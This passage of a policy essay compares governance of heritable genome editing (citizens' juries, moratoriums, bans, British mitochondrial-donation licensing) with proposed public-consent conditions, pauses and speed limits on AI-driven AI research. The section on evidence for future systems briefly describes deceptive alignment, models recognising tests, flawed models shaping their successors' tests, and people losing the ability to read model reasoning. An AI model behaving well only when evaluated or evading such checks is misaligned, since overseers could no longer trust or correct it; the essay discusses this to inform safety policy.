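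The choice of jurors matters more. Wellcome Connecting Science's *Evaluation Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023) stresses that the jurors were not a random sample of the population. Even with a random sample, 17 votes out of 21 would be compatible with public support anywhere from about 60% to 92%. There is a good argument for asking the people with the most at stake, and these jurors knew what the diseases were like. But under the all-affected principle, people who bear the risks and expect no treatment should also have a say.

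Australia's jury was closer to a cross-section of the public. Nicol and colleagues (*Genome editing*) first interviewed people to map the range of opinion, then chose 23 jurors to reflect that range and the country's demographics. The jurors met in Canberra in June 2021, heard seven experts and discussed under what conditions human genome editing might be acceptable. Asking about conditions makes it awkward to answer "never", although some jurors still had reservations about any editing.

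Most jurors thought heritable editing should wait for more research and public discussion. Nicol and colleagues noticed that their views largely matched those in earlier expert reports. Either ordinary people reach similar conclusions when they study the question, or experts' presentations shape what juries conclude. The organizers wrote that the results "should not be seen as decisive".

The British jury was part of a plan for a global assembly on the same subject, according to Involve's *UK citizens' jury on genome editing*. In Wellcome Connecting Science's *Wellcome Genome Campus Society and Ethics Research lead on a UK citizens' assembly*, Dianne Nicol, a law professor and one of the global assembly's proponents, said she didn't think the assembly should aim to answer whether to prohibit heritable editing. People who organize these deliberations see them as a source of reasons and conditions,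 so a drafter who used one as the sole test of public agreement would expect more of it than they do.

### The same two conditions for superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which makes a demand with the same structure as the 2015 summit's. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It says the prohibition should stay until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably".

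The wording reverses the biologists' priorities. They required consensus from society and required safety to be "resolved". The 2025 text requires consensus from scientists and "buy-in" from the public, which sounds weaker than consensus and is no better defined. The biologists' conditions also applied to each application separately, whereas the 2025 text has a single test for superintelligence as a whole.

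The statement covers AI-driven AI development only indirectly, because it prohibits building superintelligence, and automated research is one way to build it. Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the statement, reads it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* as forbidding any step with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence. Handing research to a capable enough system could be such a step. People who think superintelligence is far off would say it isn't, so readers would disagree about when the prohibition starts to apply.

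The signatories are unusually varied. They include five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and politicians from left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Mowshowitz recorded about 32,000 signatures in the first days, and Rost reported more than 133,000 in 2026, or roughly one person in 60,000 worldwide. The signatures show opposition in many groups, but the count can't measure buy-in because people who disagree have no petition to sign.

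The institute's poll is better evidence, though its wording may limit what we can conclude from it. According to a summary in the forum discussion *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), 64% felt superhuman AI should not be developed until it is "proven" safe, and only 5% supported "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". Few people would endorse anything described that way, so if respondents saw those words, the 5% figure is weak evidence of how many would accept fast development with regulation.

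The 64% figure is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't measure support for the two conditions. Proof is a stricter standard than scientific consensus, and the summary includes no requirement for public agreement. A respondent could want proof of safety but be happy for experts to judge it. The question was also about superhuman AI in general. Someone deciding whether a developer may let its models train their successors would want a survey question about that, one that mentions both the hoped-for cures and the risks.

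Another weakness of "buy-in" is that a company can try to manufacture it. Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the statement, recalling talk inside the company that it needed to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence) or people would not let OpenAI build it. Companies are entitled to make their case, but if a regulator measured opinion after a one-sided advertising campaign, the results would partly reflect how much was spent on the campaign.

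### Whose scientific consensus?

Interviews by Field and colleagues give some idea of how far researchers are from agreement. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen described it as a risk that would amplify the others, and 17 worried that society would adapt too slowly.

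The interviewees agreed strongly about the danger, but not about what will happen. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. To explain the disagreement, one company researcher said academics were less aware of AI's progress than many politicians were, while academics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. One academic also said that colleagues who raise the subject risk looking like cranks.

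Whether a scientific-consensus condition is met would therefore depend on who counts as a scientist. Company researchers have the best evidence but also a stake in the answer. Academics have less at stake but would have to rely on what developers chose to show them. The interviews cannot show how either group would vote. Ten participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, most of those invited never took part, and a single author devised the categories for the answers. The participants also judged the systems of 2025, well before the large rises in automation that Anthropic reported in 2026.

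### Evidence about a system that does not exist yet

Laboratories can gather safety evidence for heritable editing by editing many embryos that nobody will transfer, sequencing their DNA and counting the errors. The embryo a doctor eventually transfers will be a new one, but it will be the same kind of embryo, edited by the same procedure. Even then, the 2018 organizers warned that an edit's effects might vary between people and surroundings.

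AI-driven development weakens the inference from test results to safety. Testers can examine a developer's current model, but the developer wants permission for that model to design a second one, perhaps by an untried method, and for the second to design a third. Good results for the first model suggest that the third is safe only if each model passes on the properties that made the first one safe.

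Small risks add up along such a chain, just as they do across several developers. Suppose each handover has a 1% chance of introducing a serious flaw that the tests miss. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such flaw in 20 handovers is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

The 1% is only an illustration, and nobody has a reliable estimate. The real figure could be higher, because a flawed model might help design the tests for its successor.

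The obvious remedy is to test every successor before it does any research. This is easier with AI than with genetics, because a developer can study a new model in isolation and delete it, whereas a doctor can learn the full effects of an edit only from a living person. The 2017 committee's plan to follow families across generations would take decades, while a generation of AI models may take months. But each test interrupts the loop, and developers are automating research to go faster. A successor might also recognize that it is being tested, as today's models increasingly do. Rost points to research on "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well under evaluation and pursues different goals in use.

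Evidence about the people and procedures around the model may carry over better from one generation to the next than evidence about the model itself. If reviewers reliably catch sabotage that testers have planted in the research, there is reason to trust them with the next model too, although sabotage by a more capable model may be harder to catch. A good record over several generations would also help, but only if someone could have noticed an accident had one happened. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that people can have reason to follow an authority they don't fully understand if its directives have served them well. Rost notes that this works only while they can judge the results for themselves.

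A researcher at a frontier developer, interviewed by Field and colleagues, described how people might lose the ability to check a model in stages. First, they would no longer understand how the model worked. Then it would stop reasoning in words they could read. Finally, it would achieve things that it could not explain to them. A safety condition could use these stages as limits. For example, a permission based on reading a model's reasoning would lapse once people could no longer read it. Such a condition would depend on whether people can still check the current model, so no one would have to predict what later models will be like.

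Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe and thinks the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most other technologies. Anyone who drafts conditions on that basis has to state what level is acceptable. A developer that expects to earn billions may have a very different view of this from someone who shares the danger but gains little.

### Is consent necessary, and is it possible?

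Some writers think public buy-in is too weak a requirement. Rost cites Anthony Aguirre, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for the view that developing superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent is an impermissible imposition. The argument starts from the fact that nobody can opt out. Even people who refuse to use a company's products would be affected if its most powerful system changed the world or ended it. We don't normally let one person expose another to grave danger without asking, even if the first expects both to benefit. A surgeon who operates on a patient against the patient's will wrongs them even if the operation succeeds.

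Taken literally, this gives everyone on Earth a veto, and somebody would certainly use it. A commenter on Mowshowitz's article asked whether any technology, from fire to the cellphone, had ever met the statement's two conditions, which are much weaker than unanimous consent. Governments approve power stations and flight paths without asking each person who might be hurt. Waiting also harms people who never agreed to it, such as a patient who dies before automated research finds a cure.

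These replies show that unanimity is too much to require, but they are much less effective against a demand for some kind of collective permission. People accept the dangers of a power station partly because those dangers are limited, and partly because a government they can vote out has approved it and can close it. A developer that acts on its own judgment offers neither assurance. The patient's claim is a reason to decide promptly and to give patients a voice, but it doesn't show that the developer should decide.

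Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, objects to the conditions for different reasons. In the exchange that Mowshowitz recounts, Ball said he would have kept quiet about a statement that simply said never to build superintelligence. He objected to "until proven safe" because he couldn't see how existing research could continue in practice under that rule. He also feared that enforcing it worldwide would require an organization with almost unchecked power. Kokotajlo was surprised, since he assumed the authors had added the condition as a compromise. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that campaigners rightly demanded a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor".

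Tegmark's comparison justifies making the demand, but Ball's worry applies once legislators write it into law. Legislators eventually had to define a child. If they enact the two conditions without definitions, officials will have to decide what "consensus" and "buy-in" mean when the first application arrives, with a developer pressing for an answer, and could be as lenient or obstructive as they liked. Anyone who thinks no evidence should ever be enough would do better to argue openly for a permanent ban.

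A condition on public agreement can be demanding but still possible to meet. For example, the law could require an international citizens' assembly to publish recommendations, after which the legislature of every country with a frontier developer would have to approve a defined permission by a two-thirds vote. The permission could expire after a year. Rueda and colleagues recommend expiry dates for temporary bans so that they don't become permanent through neglect, and an expiry date would also keep a permission from outlasting public support. An expiry date would protect people only while they could still withdraw the permission, so the first approval would have to stop well short of full recursive self-improvement.

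## Moratoriums and pauses while the conditions are unmet

A moratorium is a temporary halt meant to keep anyone from using a technique before it has been shown to be safe and publicly accepted, which may take years. Its drafters have to decide what it stops and how it will end. In 2019, biologists who agreed that nobody should yet edit heritable DNA were divided over whether to call a formal halt, partly because they couldn't agree on who would lift it.

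### The 2019 proposal

In March 2019, less than four months after He Jiankui announced the twins' birth, Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and 16 other scientists and ethicists published *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* in *Nature*. Lander ran the Broad Institute, a large genetics research centre, and the other signatories included the CRISPR pioneers Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier.

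A group of scientists wanted every country to stop using edited sperm, eggs or embryos to create children. According to European Scientist's *Scientists call for a moratorium on heritable gene editing*, laboratory editing could continue as long as nobody transferred an edited embryo to a uterus. Doctors could also keep treating patients by editing their body cells.

The proposed halt had two stages. In the first, no country would allow any clinical use for a fixed period of perhaps five years. Governments would use that time to set up an international framework. Cohen (2019) reports in *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* that the framework might include a coordinating body under the World Health Organization.

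After that, a country could permit a particular use once it had taken four steps:

1. It would give public notice that it was considering the use.
2. It would discuss the pros and cons internationally, for a period that WHYY's *Call for global moratorium on creating gene-edited babies* gives as perhaps two years.
3. It would evaluate the technical, medical and ethical issues openly and conclude that the use was justified.
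4. It would establish that its own society broadly agreed, both to heritable editing in general and to this use of it.

Other countries could object during the consultation but would have no veto. Lander and his co-signatories asked governments to make voluntary pledges because they thought a treaty banning the practice would be "too rigid" and too hard to negotiate, according to Biopolitical Times' *One Week Later*. They also asked scientists to promise publicly not to start clinical editing without notice and national approval, and to report any unsanctioned attempt they learned of. At least half a dozen scientists had known what He Jiankui was doing and had kept quiet at his request.

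The proposal was more definite than the 2015 summit's condition of "broad societal consensus", because it specified whose consensus a government needed and what had to happen first. But it contained no test for consensus, so the government that wanted to go ahead would also announce whether its people agreed.

If governments had begun the five-year moratorium in March 2019, and one had given notice as soon as it ended, that country could have approved its first use in March 2026. Governments never adopted the proposal. In the Royal Society's *Statement on call for moratorium on clinical uses of heritable genome editing* (2019), the heads of the Society and two American academies shared the proposal's concerns but offered an international commission instead of endorsing it. They did say that scientists needed to reach "broad societal consensus before making any decisions", a condition the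 2018 summit's organizers had just dropped. A World Health Organization panel also sidestepped the moratorium and recommended a research registry, according to New Atlas' *WHO calls for global gene editing research registry*.

### Enforcing a halt and lifting it

David Baltimore, who had helped write the 2015 appeal for restraint, opposed the moratorium. He agreed that heritable editing was not yet safe or medically justified, but complained that the signatories were turning the issue into "one of semantics". Helen O'Neill, a geneticist at University College London, said that so many countries already prohibited it that there was effectively a global ban. Lander accepted this. He told critics to "embrace the M-word" and said he wanted countries to agree on what should come next.

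Another objection was that nobody could enforce a moratorium. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* attributes this view to Baltimore, Harvard Medical School dean George Daley, and Harvard biologist George Church. Lander replied that no one could jail a country for breaking a voluntary pledge, but that "international opprobrium" could enforce it. Condemnation probably does restrain scientists who depend on their colleagues' good opinion, but it came too late to stop He, who had hidden his work until after the twins were born.

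Jin-Soo Kim, a biologist who had helped organize the 2018 summit, thought that investigating He Jiankui and punishing him appropriately would be a better deterrent. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan supported a moratorium but wanted governments to write substantial penalties into it and deny funding, patents and regulatory review to the work. Her version would have more force, but only in countries that passed the necessary laws.

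Jennifer Doudna, who helped develop CRISPR, feared that a moratorium would drive scientists "into hiding". He Jiankui's case is weak support for this, since he hid his work when there was no moratorium. The promise to report unsanctioned attempts would have made hiding harder, although Lluís Montoliu, a Spanish geneticist, noted that none of the scientists who had known about He Jiankui's work signed the proposal.

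The strongest objection is about how the halt would be lifted. Daley asked how long it should last and who would decide to rescind it. Doudna preferred strict regulation because she thought a moratorium was "of indefinite length" and offered no path towards responsible use. *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* (Getz and Dellaire, 2019) called this "somewhat of a straw man", since the proposed halt was temporary. That was true of the first stage, which had an end date, but not of the second. A country could therefore spend decades waiting for a consensus that nobody knew how to measure.

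The legal scholar Kerry Lynn Macintosh thinks a moratorium on heritable genetic engineering would never end if lifting it required public approval. BioEdge's *When should scientists proceed with heritable genetic engineering?* summarizes an article in which she argues that people prefer the status quo and dwell on bad news, so they would refuse to approve even the correction of dangerous mutations. She also argues that unless governments allow the first uses, the public will never see any benefit that might change its mind. She would rely on expert opinion and closely regulated trials.

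She is right that a halt can prevent people from gathering the evidence that would justify ending it. But opposition to heritable editing isn't necessarily a bias. Some people object because they think it would harm disabled people or widen inequality, and a successful trial would not resolve those objections.

In *Germline genome editing*, Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) think a moratorium, national laws and a treaty would all fail. They point out that a moratorium suspends something otherwise permitted, so it needs a fixed term or a defined event that ends it. Researchers could also move to countries that had not joined. National laws would be slow to change, and legislators might care more about religion or national advantage than about the science. As for treaties, many countries that refused to support the UN's declaration on human cloning already had scientists doing advanced work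 it would have affected. The United States and China would have a similar reason to refuse a treaty on AI.

They propose an "informed adaptive consensus" instead. Scientists, clinicians and others directly involved would agree on what was acceptable at the time and revise it as they learned more. Existing institutions would help enforce the agreement. For example, leading medical journals already refuse papers that break their shared ethical rules, and hundreds of others have adopted those rules.

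This approach could keep up with the science much better than a treaty. But journals have little influence over a clinic paid by parents, and even less over an AI company that keeps its methods secret. Kaan and colleagues also distinguish their consensus from "broad societal" consensus, which they consider unachievable because so much of the world cannot take part. The people doing the work would therefore have a large role in setting its limits.

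Another critic, the British campaign Stop Designer Babies, called for a permanent global ban instead of a moratorium. It described the proposal as a way of manipulating the public into eventually accepting heritable editing. The proposal did leave open the possibility of allowing such editing later, since its signatories wrote that "no outcomes should be foreclosed".

### Bans already in force

O'Neill was largely right about existing rules. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. Five of the 75 allowed exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted the practice. The survey counted guidelines and codes as well as laws, so some of these prohibitions may carry no penalty.

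The finding weakens the claim that national rules are impractical, but 31 of the countries surveyed had no prohibition, and a clinic needs only one such country. In November 2026, the Center for Genetics and Society described an investigation by the health news outlet STAT into "three-person IVF", the mitochondrial technique that Britain licenses and the United States forbids. Clinics now routinely offer it to patients who travel to countries without regulation.

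The United States blocks heritable editing through its budget. A company must normally submit an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new drug or biological product on people. Congress attaches a condition, called a rider, to the agency's annual funding. FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* gives the fiscal 2027 wording, which bars the agency from spending money to receive applications for research that intentionally makes a heritable change to a human embryo. No such application can take effect. A separate directive stops the National Institutes of Health from funding edits to human embryos' heritable DNA, according to ISCT's *To do or not to do* (2025).

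The rider lapses unless Congress renews it, and it nearly lapsed in 2019. Representative Sanford Bishop, who chaired the subcommittee in charge, left it out of his spending bill. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reports that he then accepted it as a safeguard until the committees that set policy could act. Representative Nita Lowey also accepted it, but complained that it was a "blanket denial" that ignored the merits of each case.

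A ban that must be renewed every year can't survive through neglect. However, Congress could end this one by deleting a paragraph, without anyone finding that the technique was safe or that the public wanted it. While the rider lasts, the FDA cannot review an application, so nobody learns what evidence the agency would accept.

South Africa has recently taken a route similar to the one Lander and Baylis wanted. Its research ethics council published guidelines in 2024 with a section on heritable editing, then withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates raised concerns. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that a national consultation began in October 2026 by asking under what circumstances, "if any", the country should allow heritable editing.

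### The ten-year call and the 2026 preprint

In May 2025, three organizations that represent the gene and cell therapy field called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable gene editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) quotes Bruce Levine, a gene therapy researcher, as saying that scientists lacked the tools to make such editing safe "for at least the next 10 years". The organizations also saw no compelling medical need for it. They wanted stronger legal prohibitions, no academic or financial rewards for unsanctioned work, and limits on access to the necessary equipment and materials.

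These organizations have an interest in the halt because their members develop treatments that edit body cells, and another scandal over edited babies could damage trust in those treatments. That interest may explain why an industry group would ask for restraint, though it doesn't make their argument wrong. Frontier AI developers have no comparable product that would gain from a halt to automated research.

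The three bodies repeated the call in November 2025, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), after news reports of commercial efforts to make heritable editing seem normal. By August 2026 the end date had become less clear. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, argued against any use for at least ten years, but also wanted a moratorium until legal frameworks existed and society reached a consensus. Such a moratorium could run indefinitely, as Doudna had feared in 2019.

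In June 2026, a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University posted a preprint on editing human embryos at the single-cell stage. The team used base editing, which can change a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, to target one gene that regulates cholesterol and two that produce the fetal form of hemoglobin. Dattaro (2026) reports in *Experts call human-embryo-editing study a 'gateway' to ethically questionable uses* that the edited embryos had no chromosomal abnormalities or large deletions. The embryos survived only when the team delivered the editing tool as a protein, and stopped developing when it used RNA.

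Egli's team did not intend the embryos for pregnancies and called clinical use "premature". Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said the study did not establish safety across the whole genome. He also found the work's medical purpose unclear, because the embryos had carried no disease-causing mutation to correct.

The dispute that followed was partly about what the halt covered. The 2019 proposal would have allowed Egli's experiment. The objections in the 2025 announcement were also mainly to clinical use, yet the head of one of the three organizations said the work "flew in the face of" the moratorium, according to Ctrl Alt Human's *Human Possibilities* (2026). Knoepfler, a stem cell biologist, took the narrower view in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026), where he renewed his call for a temporary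 moratorium on heritable editing but opposed a ban on laboratory work like Egli's.

*Human Possibilities* concludes that a moratorium "has no teeth" and restrains only people who are already careful. But if the moratorium never covered laboratory research, this episode is poor evidence for that conclusion, since nobody is known to have started a pregnancy. A better lesson is that a halt needs written limits that its sponsors agree on.

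Later proposals conflict. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) describes an October article by Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson, who want enforceable international rules before heritable gene editing reaches patients. In November, the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argued that new molecular ways of reversing an edit undermine the case for prohibition, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026). Reliable reversal would address the worry about later generations, but an edit could still harm a child before anyone reversed it.

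### Halts proposed for AI

The first prominent call for an AI pause was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They wanted developers to spend the time writing shared safety rules. The leading developers did not pause, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, founded the AI company xAI that year. The letter set a minimum length for the pause but named nobody to decide whether the new rules were good enough for training to resume.

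The Sanders–Casar bill avoids that problem by permanently banning superintelligence and systems with "precursor" traits. No safety result or public vote would end the ban, so a later Congress would have to repeal it. This suits people who think no evidence could ever be enough, but for everyone else it has the drawback Macintosh saw in genetics, that a country that never allows the research cannot find out whether it could have been done safely. Khanna's planned bill would instead bar self-improving models until safeguards exist and an agency approves.

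Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* argued for having the option of a verifiable pause. The pause would depend on rival laboratories also stopping and being able to check on one another, which is a sensible answer to the fear that only careful developers will stop. But until somebody builds a way to check, the proposal does not require Anthropic to do anything.

By November, Dario Amodei was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop development if it no longer believed it could be done safely, which leaves that judgment to the company.

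He proposed a "speed limit" instead. His essay distinguishes ordinary uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data, from "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He thinks any company that attempted full RSI would be acting dangerously. To separate the two, he suggests requiring a waiting period before anyone uses a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

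| Halt | What it stops | What starts it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 gene-editing proposal | Creating children from edited embryos, eggs or sperm | Governments' pledges | Perhaps five years, then each country decides after consultation and consensus |
| US budget rider | FDA review of such work | Each year's spending law | Congress leaves it out |
| 2025 gene-therapy call | Heritable editing in the clinic | Governments' agreement | After ten years, or later |
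| 2023 AI pause letter | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Laboratories' agreement, or government order | After at least six months, with nobody named to end it |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence and its "precursors" | Enactment | Congress repeals it |
| Anthropic's June 2026 option | Development at several leading laboratories | Shared conditions that each can verify | Depends on the agreement |
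| Amodei's speed limit | Using a new model to improve later ones | A significantly more capable model | Automatically, after 60 to 90 days or longer |

Of these, the speed limit is the easiest to lift, because each wait expires on its own and a drafter does not have to define consensus or choose who declares it. But the end of a wait does not show that a model is safe. If a model designed its successor with no human involved, and the successor sat idle for 90 days before designing the next one, that would be full recursive self-improvement and would still comply with the limit. The speed limit gives people time to examine each model, so its value depends on whether they use that time and whether someone can refuse permission at the end. Amodei separately proposes letting the government block training or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.

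The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" also needs a measure. A developer could improve a model in many small steps and argue that none of them was significant.

### How much time a delay buys

Anthropic has already tried two small delays. In one, it put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the long initial run in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers someone would need to steal the model, and to improve the model's alignment. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if necessary.

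Anthropic also adopted a version of the speed limit as an experiment. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project research group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

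Both could be right. Amodei was comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and the company could lose much of that lead in six weeks. Lifland was asking when dangerous AI will arrive. Anthropic's research continued during those six weeks, so the company could start the delayed run with better methods and recover most of the lost time.

The 14-day wait is shorter but may have more effect, because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that keeping it in place throughout the acceleration would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the figures for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental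 improvement.

Postponing a single run doesn't slow the self-improvement loop afterwards, whereas a compulsory wait adds time to every cycle. A wait that covered every improvement would also keep the cycle time from shrinking towards zero. Ord proved that growth can't become unlimited by a fixed date unless the cycle time shrinks in this way.

Under Chan and colleagues' central estimates, software quality would double nine times in about 17 months after full automation, and the ninth doubling would take about two weeks. If each doubling required one new model, eight waits of 14 days would add less than four months, but eight waits of 90 days would add about two years. The actual delay would be shorter because the previous model could keep working during each wait, and a developer could shorten it further by saving up improvements for fewer, larger releases. Even so, a wait that looks trivial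 today could later take up half of each cycle, which is a reason to put it in law before the cycles get short.

### Anthropic's motives, a full pause and China

Some critics doubt that Anthropic's restraint is significant. Amodei describes the company's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which it demonstrates responsible practices and other companies copy them because they compete for the same staff and customers. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to do this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company is also racing to superintelligence and encourages its rivals to do the same. He thinks the safety standard at Anthropic's "top" is "woefully inadequate", and notes that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place.

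Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with sometimes doing the right thing even when it hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't. Its commercial motive is hard to separate from its safety motive. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before Amodei published the essay, and a law that made every developer wait would hurt its business less than waiting alone. Such a law would also be safer than a voluntary wait, so a regulator can judge the proposal without determining Anthropic's motives.

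Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and negotiators would then try hard for an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Unlike the 2023 letter, this plan specifies what would end the pause, although officials would still have to judge whether China was negotiating in good faith or stalling.

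The main objection to stopping first is the fear of losing to China. Amodei shares that fear, and wants to keep restrictions on chip exports while seeking cooperation with China on safety. But he argues that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

Whether the American lead allows enough caution depends on how long it takes to make AI safe. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay development by a few months, which a lead of several months might cover. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so he considers an agreement with China probably unavoidable. He reads Amodei's essay as implying that a domestic slowdown could be enough. If Lifland's timeline is right, a halt by the United States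 alone can't last until its conditions are met.

A country that pauses AI research alone may have to resume before it has answered the questions that prompted the pause. Governments did not face this problem with heritable gene editing. A country that banned it lost little if its neighbour allowed it, so 75 countries could prohibit it without waiting for the rest.

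## Granting and supervising permission by licence

A country can ban an activity but allow exceptions case by case. Britain did this with mitochondrial donation, which changes the DNA a child inherits by replacing faulty mitochondria instead of editing genes.

Mitochondria carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause incurable disease of the heart, brain and muscles. The British births used a method called pronuclear transfer, in which doctors fertilize the mother's egg and a donor's egg, then replace the nuclear DNA in the donor's egg with the parents' nuclear DNA. The child gets nearly all of its DNA from its parents and most or all of its mitochondrial DNA from the donor.

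### From first review to first results

| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament bars altered embryos but allows for an exception | November 2008 | – |
| Government asks for a scientific review | February 2011 | 27 months |
| Public consultation opens | September 2012 | 19 months |
| Both Houses of Parliament approve the exception | February 2015 | 29 months |
| Regulator agrees to accept applications | December 2016 | 22 months |
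| Regulator licenses a clinic in Newcastle | March 2017 | 3 months |
| Regulator approves the first two patients | Early 2018 | About 11 months |
| Clinic's researchers report eight births | July 2025 | About 7½ years |

The 2008 law let ministers propose an exception only to prevent serious mitochondrial disease, and both Houses of Parliament had to consent. The regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), convened a scientific panel that reported in 2011, 2013, 2014 and 2016. The panel found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe, but it asked for specific further experiments and checked the results in later reviews. In 2012 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, concluded that the treatment would be ethical if it proved safe and effective.

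The HFEA's consultation that year combined workshops, public meetings, an opinion survey and an open questionnaire, and the HFEA told ministers that it had found broad support. In 2014 the health department held a second consultation, on draft regulations. Most of the roughly 1,850 respondents opposed them, but ministers went ahead. The respondents were self-selected, so they were not a fair sample of the public. But the department had also decided in principle to allow the techniques before it asked how to regulate them, a habit that Hurlbut criticized in scientists.

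The House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 after a 90-minute debate. Opponents argued that nobody could know the treatment was safe for children or their descendants, that it destroyed embryos, and that it would make other heritable changes easier to accept. Some pointed out that a woman could avoid passing on the disease by using a donor's egg, though the child would not be genetically hers. In the House of Lords, Lord Deben proposed waiting until a joint committee of both Houses had examined the safety and legality of the techniques. The Lords rejected this by 280 votes to 48.

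The regulations named two techniques and set two tests for each case. The HFEA had to find a particular risk that the woman's eggs or embryos would carry mitochondrial faults, and a significant risk that a child with those faults would develop serious disease. Parliament did not set a maximum level of faulty DNA or specify laboratory methods. The HFEA waited for the panel's fourth review, which recommended cautious use where embryo testing was unlikely to help. It then licensed the clinic, and a committee decides each patient's case.

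By July 2025 the committee had approved 35 patients. The Newcastle team reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 22 women had begun the procedure and seven had given birth to eight children, including identical twins. Another woman was pregnant. The share of faulty mitochondrial DNA in the newborns' blood ranged from undetectable to 16%, well below the level that usually causes disease. One child had high blood fats and an irregular heartbeat, which responded to treatment, and another had seizures that stopped without treatment. All eight were developing normally. The team plans to examine the children until they are five.

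This is encouraging, but eight children are too few to establish safety. Even if none of them has a given serious problem, its true rate could be as high as about 31%, at the usual 95% limit. The oldest children were only about two, and doctors cannot yet know whether the girls will pass on any problem. Parents can also decline follow-up. Careful licensing does not guarantee openness. In 2023, the public learned of the first births only through a freedom of information request by *The Guardian*.

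Other countries had no vote on this. More than 50 members of Italy's parliament publicly urged the Lords to refuse, warning of effects on the whole human species. Many European states have joined the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 treaty that forbids deliberate changes to descendants' genomes, but Britain never signed it. The stronger justification for deciding alone is that each approval concerned one family and would not force Italians to change how they had children.

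### The parts of a licence

The legal prohibition puts the burden on a British clinic to show that its treatment is safe, rather than on the regulator to show that it isn't. Parliament defines what may be exempt, and the HFEA decides whether a given clinic and patient qualify. The conditions limit who may receive treatment and how. Follow-up shows whether the original judgment was right, and the HFEA can suspend or revoke the licence of a clinic that breaks its terms.

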